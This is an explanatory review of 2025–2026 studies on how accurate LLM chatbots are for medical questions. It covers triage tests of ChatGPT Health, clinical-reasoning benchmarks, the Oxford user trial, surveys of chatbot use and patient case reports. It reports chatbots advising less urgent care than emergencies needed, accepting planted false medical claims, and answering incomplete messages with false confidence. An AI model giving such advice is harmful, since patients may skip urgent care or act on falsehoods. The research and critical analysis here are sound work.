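Strict marking explains much of the highest failure rate. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models during 2025, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The team, based largely at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, used 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model worked through each case in stages, from a differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the symptoms) to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key, one student to each answer.

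The manual's questions ask the reader to select every option that applies. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. By that standard, the models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Yet their average accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%.

Differential diagnosis was the hardest stage, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. Suppose that a question lists ten possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it judges all ten correctly is

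0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

so it fails the question 80% of the time, although it is right about most of the list. How much a failure matters depends on which diagnosis the model left out. Missing a heart attack could kill the patient, while adding an unlikely infection might only lead to an unnecessary test.

Once the models had all the relevant information, they did much better. Mass General Brigham reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. This is a concern for patients, who usually consult a chatbot before anyone has examined them or done any tests. But no doctors took the test, so it can't show that doctors would have produced better lists if marked the same way.

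The researchers had also turned off web search and any optional reasoning settings, to measure the models without extra help. Someone using a chatbot with those features might get better answers. But the cases are freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training, which would have raised their scores.

### Why did ChatGPT Health miss half of the emergencies?

For patients, the most worrying error is probably advice to stay at home when they need urgent care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York started testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care and where to get it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report that the chatbot advised less urgent care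 than was needed in 52% of its responses to emergencies.

The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that included findings such as test results. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right level of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The team varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total.

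The emergency figure came from only two of these scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health, which ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking, underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma but 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. In a further test, it recognised the emergency in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery).

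If the six emergencies count equally, the failure rate falls from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the true rate, because the researchers didn't choose the six to represent the emergencies that people ask about. The 16 variants of a case also provide much less information than 16 different cases would. The test does show that ChatGPT Health was reliable on some well-known emergencies and very unreliable on at least one that was harder to recognise.

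The asthma responses also show why a reader might not notice the mistake. In one, ChatGPT Health correctly explained that slightly raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of inadequate breathing. It then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A reader could check each fact in that explanation and still accept the wrong advice unless they knew how quickly such an attack can get worse.

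Another failure was harder to predict. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking an overdose and the case included no test results, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses. When the case included normal test results, it never displayed the banner, although the results had no bearing on the risk of suicide.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Riddle that the test didn't represent how people actually use ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, because the researchers' prompt required a choice of one of four levels of care. A normal reply might recommend an appointment the next day but also list the signs that mean the patient should go to hospital at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that real users would probably fare worse because they leave out symptoms and rarely have test results to give.

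The participants in the MIT study were not patients and did not act on the advice, but Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that patients act on LLMs' medical advice "regardless of its quality".

They also found that ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to clear non-urgent cases, but never sent those patients to an emergency department. Where the physicians considered either of two neighbouring levels of care reasonable, it recommended less than the lowest safe level in only 3 of 480 responses. A single percentage for "wrong triage" would combine needless appointments with missed emergencies, which are far more dangerous.

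### Mistakes that start with the user

Chatbots can also repeat false claims they are given. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, also at Mount Sinai, measured this in a paper that The Lancet Digital Health published online in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of material they used: health myths from Reddit, 300 short cases written and checked by physicians, and real hospital discharge notes with one made-up recommendation added. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

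In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports results for 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries. With neutral wording, the models accepted 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit but 46.1% of those in discharge notes. They accepted more false claims when the query attributed them to an experienced senior clinician, but appeals to popularity, such as saying that many people supported the claim, lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. The models seem to have learned to discount arguments common in online misinformation and to give too much weight to medical language.

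Results varied widely among the 20 models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of all the false claims, while some others, including the small model Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted over 60%. Few patients knowingly consult a model that small, so an average over all 20 is a poor guide to the chatbots most people use.

Every query contained a falsehood, so these percentages also don't measure error rates for ordinary health questions. Estimating the risk to users would require knowing how often their messages contain false claims. If 5% of messages contained one and the model accepted 10.6% of those, it would accept a false claim in about 0.5% of all messages. The risk would be much higher for people with a mistaken belief about their treatment.

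Web search may help a chatbot stay up to date, but it can also lead it to repeat false claims. In 2024, as Cha recounts, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted fake studies about it online. One of the papers stated that it was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to people who described their symptoms.

### Were the tested versions out of date?

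Developers have often released a newer version of a chatbot by the time a journal publishes a test of it. OpenAI told Riddle that an Oxford trial, in which laypeople consulted chatbots about symptoms, had used an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. When Cha asked about the tests by Tiller's team and by Rao and colleagues, OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI didn't respond. Anthropic replied that its policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted medical decisions. Cha noted that developers had updated many of the tested models. Meta had released a new version that month, using training data prepared with over 1,000 physicians, and OpenAI was working with more than 250 physicians.

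The objection is partly fair. Tiller's results were 14 months old when they appeared in BMJ Open. They were 16 months old in June, when Houston (2026) wrote in the Irish Times article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers were highly problematic. The article added no evidence about the chatbots of that summer.

But the physicians' involvement doesn't show how much the answers improved. Rao and colleagues' results suggest steady, moderate progress. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and models built for step-by-step reasoning had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. Each score is the area inside a five-sided chart of a model's accuracy on five types of question, not the percentage of correct answers. A model with the same accuracy *a* on all five types would score *a*², so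 the two averages correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 82%. Differential diagnosis remained the weakest area even for the newest models.

Two papers from late 2026 tested more recent chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November, compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on patients' questions about breathing problems. The researchers decided in advance how urgent each question was, and collected 150 responses from each chatbot.

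| Recommended too little urgency | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 responses | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| 50 responses to high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

ChatGPT's 8% is much lower than the 52% for ChatGPT Health in January, but the difference doesn't measure how much the chatbot improved between versions. The cases differed, and the November researchers accepted some recommendations that didn't exactly match their reference level. The 8% represents only four responses, and if the responses are treated as independent, the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. All three chatbots underestimated urgency more often in high-risk cases, where such errors could do the most harm, than they did overall.

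The other paper, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested four chatbots on 11 questions each about injuries to a structure of cartilage and ligaments in the wrist. The researchers found an inaccurate or misleading statement in four of Copilot's answers and four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but none in those from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. In total, 8 of the 44 answers (18%) contained such a statement, and the researchers judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. Eleven correct answers are too few to prove that a chatbot is reliable, since one that was wrong 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right.

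Neither paper covers the leading models that developers released in autumn 2026. Those may well be more accurate, but the published tests can't show by how much. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out that a company can change the model behind a chatbot while keeping the name. A result for "ChatGPT" is therefore of little use without a date and a model version.

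### Compared with a doctor

Doctors also make mistakes, and some of these tests would have looked different if they had included doctors' scores. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, published in July 2026, compared chatbot models with clinicians on written primary care cases from Kenya. The models, which included o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, did better than the clinicians on most measures of quality, especially safety and accurate reasoning. The clinicians often left out critical information. However, the models wrote much longer answers, which may have earned them credit for completeness, and clinicians who write short answers to test cases may do more for patients in person.

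A September 2026 test of prenatal diagnosis, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, found that ChatGPT-5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 got perfect scores on questions that asked them to match related facts. But on cases that required combining a patient's history with test results, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician. Overall, the models did at least as well as a mid-career doctor.

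For someone who can't see a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or a relative. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use AI advice, which he told Riddle is "substantially better than nothing." Adam Rodman, who studies medical AI at Harvard Medical School, recommends it for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards, but discourages people from using it to decide how urgent an emergency is.

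## What do people decide when they consult a chatbot about symptoms?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to describe it, make sense of the reply and decide whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital. Accuracy tests usually skip these steps by giving the model a complete case, and the MIT participants only rated finished answers. A randomised trial at the University of Oxford covered the whole process. People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up as they usually would, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Often they didn't use a correct suggestion the chatbot had given them.

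### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports the trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the team combined their lists.

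Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. People in the fourth, a control group, could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

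Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, and each group produced 600 responses. In each response, they chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant to the choice. The team counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

For comparison, the team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
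|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final response | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

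On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%.

The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition, then roughly 47% of the control group's did, which fits the figure of more than 40% in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The abstract understates this result by describing the chatbot users only as "no better than the control group".

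None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the controls in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all 2,400 responses, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

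In their online summary, Bean and colleagues go further and write that "people are better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this for naming a condition, but it found no difference in decisions about care, which matter more to a patient's safety. The controls could use Google and the NHS website, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all.

### Where did the right answer get lost?

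Participants had the whole scenario in front of them, but many told the chatbot only part of it. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only partial information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

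In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for health information, 6 of the 15 participants worried that if they began with their most serious symptoms, they would forget to mention something else important.

Two conversations with GPT-4o show how much one detail can matter. Both participants had the scenario of a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding between the brain and the tissues that cover it. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, includes both messages. One participant described a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended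 painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also had a stiff neck and couldn't stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Only the second message mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues point out. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding and perhaps the most important fact in the scenario, but GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache began. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is also reason enough to suspect meningitis, which GPT-4o raised as a possibility in the other conversation. Bean told the New York Times that users shouldn't have to come up with the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors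 do.

Some of the models' other mistakes had little to do with missing symptoms. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the participant provided more details. In two others, it focused almost entirely on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Participants could sometimes correct a model's mistakes. One participant, whose scenario was about renal colic (kidney stone pain), steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the correct conclusion.

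Even when a conversation included a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final response. GPT-4o named one in 65.7% of its conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' final responses contained one. So in at least three out of ten conversations, the participant had seen a relevant condition and didn't write it down. The same is true of the other two models.

The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

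Adam Mahdi, the paper's senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This describes the results for identifying conditions well, but fits the results for choosing a level of care less well. A participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice would still have chosen the right level of care only about 56% of the time.

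### Did people trust the chatbots too little or too much?

The MIT participants accepted most of the low-accuracy answers, which looks like trusting too easily. Many of the Oxford participants instead failed to use correct advice, a mistake known as underuse, and left out the right condition. The headline claim that people trust whatever an AI tells them can't explain these omissions.

About 61% of the conditions participants named were not on the doctors' list. Some of these presumably came from the chatbots, so participants didn't simply ignore the chatbots' suggestions. Someone can rely on a chatbot too much and too little in the same response, by picking a wrong suggestion and dropping the right one.

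Both studies fit a simpler explanation, that laypeople find it hard to tell good medical advice from bad. The task then affects which mistake they make. The MIT participants judged one answer at a time and could accept them all. The Oxford participants chose from several suggestions, and most named only one or two conditions, so a poor choice often meant leaving out the correct one.

Leaving out a condition also doesn't prove that a participant distrusted it, since they might have accepted everything the chatbot wrote and named only the condition that seemed most likely. The team traced conditions through the conversations but didn't publish a similar count of how often people followed the chatbots' advice on where to seek care. That count would be a better test of overreliance, because going to the wrong place can do more harm than misnaming an illness.

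The survey at the end of the trial comes closer to measuring trust. Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, although their decisions had been no better. This may be a sign of overtrust, but the other two chatbots had no such effect. Participants also had some sense of when they were right, since they tended to be more confident in their correct choices of care than in their wrong ones.

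Participants varied widely in how they treated the chatbots. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another appears to have withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

### What if nobody has to describe the symptoms?

In an earlier German trial, ChatGPT didn't improve people's decisions even when they only read its advice instead of talking to it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues gave 600 laypeople one case each in March 2024. The 27 cases came from real patients, who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants couldn't leave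 anything out.

| Correct decisions | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Cases that needed a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

Ada improved decisions mainly by persuading people that they could safely look after themselves. ChatGPT made people more cautious, and they correctly chose self-care only half as often as before. Both changes were statistically significant. ChatGPT's overall score counts a needless appointment the same as a missed emergency. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 20 of 22 people recognised an emergency, up from 15, but the group was small and the difference was not significant. The trial therefore can't rule out that ChatGPT helped in emergencies, where help mattered most.

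After reading ChatGPT's advice, 83% of participants kept their original decision, though many may have done so because ChatGPT agreed with it. Of the 50 who changed their decision, 39 chose more urgent care.

Kopka and colleagues also counted how often people took up correct advice and resisted incorrect advice. These counts would be the most useful for comparing underuse with overreliance, but they contain errors. The paper reports that 170 people in the Ada group were wrong at first and then received correct advice, but its accuracy figures imply that only about 141 of the group's 301 members were wrong at first. For ChatGPT, it reports 38 out of 52 as 57%, but the correct figure is 73%. The trial data are public, so other researchers could redo the counts.

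The team also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools, and their comments suggest why good advice can go unused. The interviewees readily accepted recommendations that matched their own experience. One person found ChatGPT's answer too generic because it began with advice that any health guide would give. Another had been fairly sure that a problem wasn't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. People who couldn't make sense of conflicting information tended to decide to see a doctor quickly. This is usually safe, but it could fill clinics with people who don't need to be there.

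How readily people follow advice also seems to depend on the decision. In an earlier trial by Kopka and others, *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 77.7% of 494 participants followed a decision aid's advice. The paper contrasts this with a study in which only a minority of people told by a symptom checker to go to the emergency department did so. It also cites a study in which most patients in a clinic's waiting room kept to their own assessment. The paper suggests that people may depend less on a symptom checker when choosing between emergency and ordinary care than when deciding whether they need a doctor at all.

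### How far do the Oxford results apply to real patients?

Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research network at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. The participants received £2.25 each, and some may have typed as little as they could. A patient with the worst headache of their life would probably mention how suddenly it started. But in some ways real patients have a harder task, because they have no written list of symptoms to copy from and may be frightened or in pain. So real decisions could be better or worse than those in the trial.

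The scenarios described common conditions, and Bean and colleagues warn that the results might differ for rare illnesses or unusual symptoms. People can often recognise a cold or hay fever without help. A chatbot might be more useful for a condition they have never heard of, but they would also find it harder to judge whether its suggestion was right.

The other obvious objection is that the trial tested older models. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the models behind ChatGPT in early 2026 were significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which OpenAI had since retired. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including errors in potentially urgent situations. According to OpenAI, the newer models were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

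Follow-up questions are the improvement most relevant to this trial, since GPT-4o might have learned about the sudden headache by asking. But "six times" is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the old model asked a question in 2% of conversations, the new ones would ask one in only 12%. OpenAI's figures also cover only what the models write, and the trial gives good reason to doubt that better answers automatically lead to better decisions.

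Bean and colleagues tested whether standard benchmarks could predict how well people would do with a chatbot. For some scenarios, a model scored more than 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct response. The team also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the human participants. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A company that tests its chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients could therefore miss the failures that the trial found.

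In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers reply that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Researchers cut off the second half of a user's last message to see whether a model would notice that something was missing. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 sometimes gave a confident, definitive answer anyway. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had no substantive failure of this kind in 50 test items, so the problem seems avoidable.

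*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyzes real conversations between ChatGPT and users in four countries of the Global South, including India and Nigeria. The share of responses rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that each upgrade makes the advice safer for the people who ask for it. It doesn't prove that the newer models were worse, because people may have started to bring them more serious problems. The analysis also doesn't show what users decided after reading the responses.

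### Does it help if the chatbot asks the questions?

People seem to like a chatbot that asks for details before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 163 people, who asked about their own health. In a randomised comparison, participants rated a chatbot designed to seek more context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings don't show whether participants also made better decisions, and the MIT study shows that people can rate weak advice highly.

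In a much larger Google experiment, such questions also improved the diagnosis. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited Fitbit app users in the United States who had symptoms of their own, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. It randomly assigned users to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as people normally do with a general chatbot. The other four asked for more information, using either a doctor's standard questions or questions the chatbot chose itself.

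Physicians then assessed the results for 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. They counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The versions with standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions 72.1%. All four did significantly better than the user-led version. Since people were randomly assigned to versions, the questions probably made the difference.

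This is a promising remedy for the missing symptoms in the Oxford trial, and it worked with people who were actually unwell. But Breda and colleagues did not measure what people did next, and a list of five possible diagnoses leaves the user with the same kind of choice the Oxford participants made badly. Someone who reads that a headache could be a migraine, a tension headache, sinusitis, meningitis or a haemorrhage still has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

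Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in which an AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before they saw a doctor. Its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of the cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but up to six conversations needed a doctor's correction or addition, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. The patients had already decided to see a doctor, so the study is weak evidence about people who are still deciding whether to see one.

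Cotte and colleagues did study that decision. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment…*, they looked at the care patients intended to seek, and the care they actually sought, after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Like the German trial, this is evidence that software can improve laypeople's decisions about care. But both studies used tools designed for assessing symptoms, and people who consult a general chatbot may not get the same benefit.

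## Do people act on bad AI health advice, and are they harmed?

Some people act on bad health advice from chatbots, and doctors have published accounts of patients who were harmed. Nobody knows how many such patients there are. Surveys from 2026 give a fair idea of how many people consult chatbots about their health and a rougher idea of how many then skip the doctor, but pollsters can't tell which of those people needed a doctor.

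### From saying to doing

The MIT participants only stated what they would do. Many people who sincerely intend to exercise more or finish a course of tablets never do. Acting on an intention is harder than marking it on a five-point scale, because it can mean losing a day's pay or waiting a long time.

The harm from overtrust depends on the advice. In the symptom-checker study that Kopka and others cite, most people didn't follow advice to go to the emergency department. Advice to stay at home takes no effort to follow and is often what the person hoped to hear. People therefore probably act on false reassurance more readily than on a false alarm, though an average rating for "would follow the advice" doesn't show any such difference.

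People who are actually ill can also be more willing to act on an answer than they would expect. The patients interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* mostly turned to AI when their symptoms were worrying but not clearly serious, often at night or when they were alone. Others couldn't easily get time off work or faced a long wait at the hospital. One described symptoms that were "not serious enough to go to the hospital" but uncomfortable if left untreated. Someone in that position hasn't decided what to do, so they may act on a single answer.

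### How many people use chatbots for health, and do they trust them?

OpenAI's figure of more than 40 million people a day asking health questions, which Riddle reported in March 2026, covers ChatGPT alone. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, gives OpenAI's weekly figure as over 230 million people worldwide. If both figures are right, the average person who asks about health does so on little more than one day a week, since 40 million a day adds up to 280 million over seven days. Science News reported the 40 million as the number of questions rather than people, though one person may ask several.

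The most detailed survey is from KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, which questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March. Of these, 32% had used AI tools or chatbots in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine.

| Finding | Group | Share |
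|---|---|---|
| Used AI for physical health in the past year | All adults | 29% |
| Used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care | All adults | 16% |
| Trust AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information | Users | 69% |
| Trust AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information | Non-users | 18% |
| "Very satisfied" with the answers | Users | 19% |
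| Later followed up with a doctor or other provider | Users | 58% |

"Users" in the table are the 407 people who had asked AI about their physical health, and figures for them have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The two trust figures combine to about 33% of all adults (0.29 × 69 + 0.71 × 18), so most Americans don't trust AI for health information even "a fair amount". This seems to conflict with headlines about "people" trusting AI over doctors. Users trust it far more than non-users do, but the poll can't show whether using a chatbot raised their trust or whether people who already trusted AI were more likely to try it. When KFF asked users why they had turned to AI, only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as what a health care provider would tell them, though 65% called this at least a minor reason.

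In an earlier survey by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, about one in four adults had used AI for health information. The survey covered more than 5,500 adults from October to December 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). KFF's figure of 32% may be higher because use grew over the winter or because the questions were worded differently. Tim Lash of the West Health Policy Center told Cha that respondents split into roughly equal thirds who used AI and trusted it, used it but didn't trust it, or were unsure. Many people evidently consult AI despite having doubts about it, as they do with web searches, so the number of users overstates how many people trust the advice.

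### How many people skip the doctor because of a chatbot?

If 58% of users followed up with a doctor, about 42% didn't, or roughly 12% of all US adults. KFF found that 21% of adults aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about their physical health and then not seen a doctor. That is more than half of the 36% in that age group who had used AI for physical health.

These figures don't show that a chatbot kept anyone from seeing a doctor. Some users will have asked about a cold, and others wanted help with a test result their doctor had already given them. The pollsters didn't ask what the chatbot had recommended, so someone who correctly stayed home on its advice counts the same as someone who ignored its advice to get help.

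The West Health-Gallup survey is more relevant because it covered visits that people would otherwise have made. Cha reports that 14% of respondents, "or about 14 million people", had skipped seeing a provider because of information or advice from AI. Those numbers are inconsistent, since 14% of the roughly 270 million US adults would be about 38 million. If the 14% applies only to the quarter who used AI for health, the total is about 9 million. HealthDay instead gives 14% as the share of recent users who said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit. The safest reading is that several million Americans believe they skipped a visit because of AI.

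Even an exact figure would measure avoided visits, not harm. Skipping an unnecessary appointment benefits the patient and whoever gets the slot. PBS quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or keep an eye on an ailment. She may be right nearly every time. To find out, someone would have to follow up people like her and check which skipped visits mattered.

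PBS concludes from KFF's figures that AI tools haven't stopped people from seeking professional care, since about eight in ten adults had consulted a professional for health information. This is reassuring evidence that AI hasn't replaced professionals entirely, but someone who saw a doctor about her blood pressure and skipped an appointment about a lump on a chatbot's advice would still count as having consulted a professional.

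A later KFF poll, from June 2026, found that most people who use social media and AI for health information are confident they can tell true information from false, and that few confirm it with a doctor or another source most of the time. This is consistent with the March figure of 58%, which counted people who had followed up with a doctor even once in a year.

### Three patients

In the best-known case of injury, a 60-year-old man poisoned himself with sodium bromide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and he tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily and treated him for psychosis. His blood test seemed to show too much chloride, because large amounts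 of bromide interfere with the usual chloride test. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the reference range.

As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and found only literature on cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to try eliminating chloride. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after going home.

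His doctors never saw the conversation, so what ChatGPT wrote to him is unknown. They think any suggestion to swap the chemicals was probably for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT recommended eating sodium bromide.

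The title of Eichenberger and colleagues' case report uses the phrase "influenced by", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The press was less careful. Vice reported that ChatGPT "told him to replace table salt with sodium bromide", and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) accuses the New York Post of sensationalising the case report with a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice".

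*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second patient, a 63-year-old man in Switzerland whose conversation with ChatGPT survives. He had episodes of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He called the doctor who had performed it, who put the symptoms down to harmless after-effects but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, the man was already wondering about a stroke, and he consulted ChatGPT 3.5 in the hope of a milder explanation that would save him the trip.

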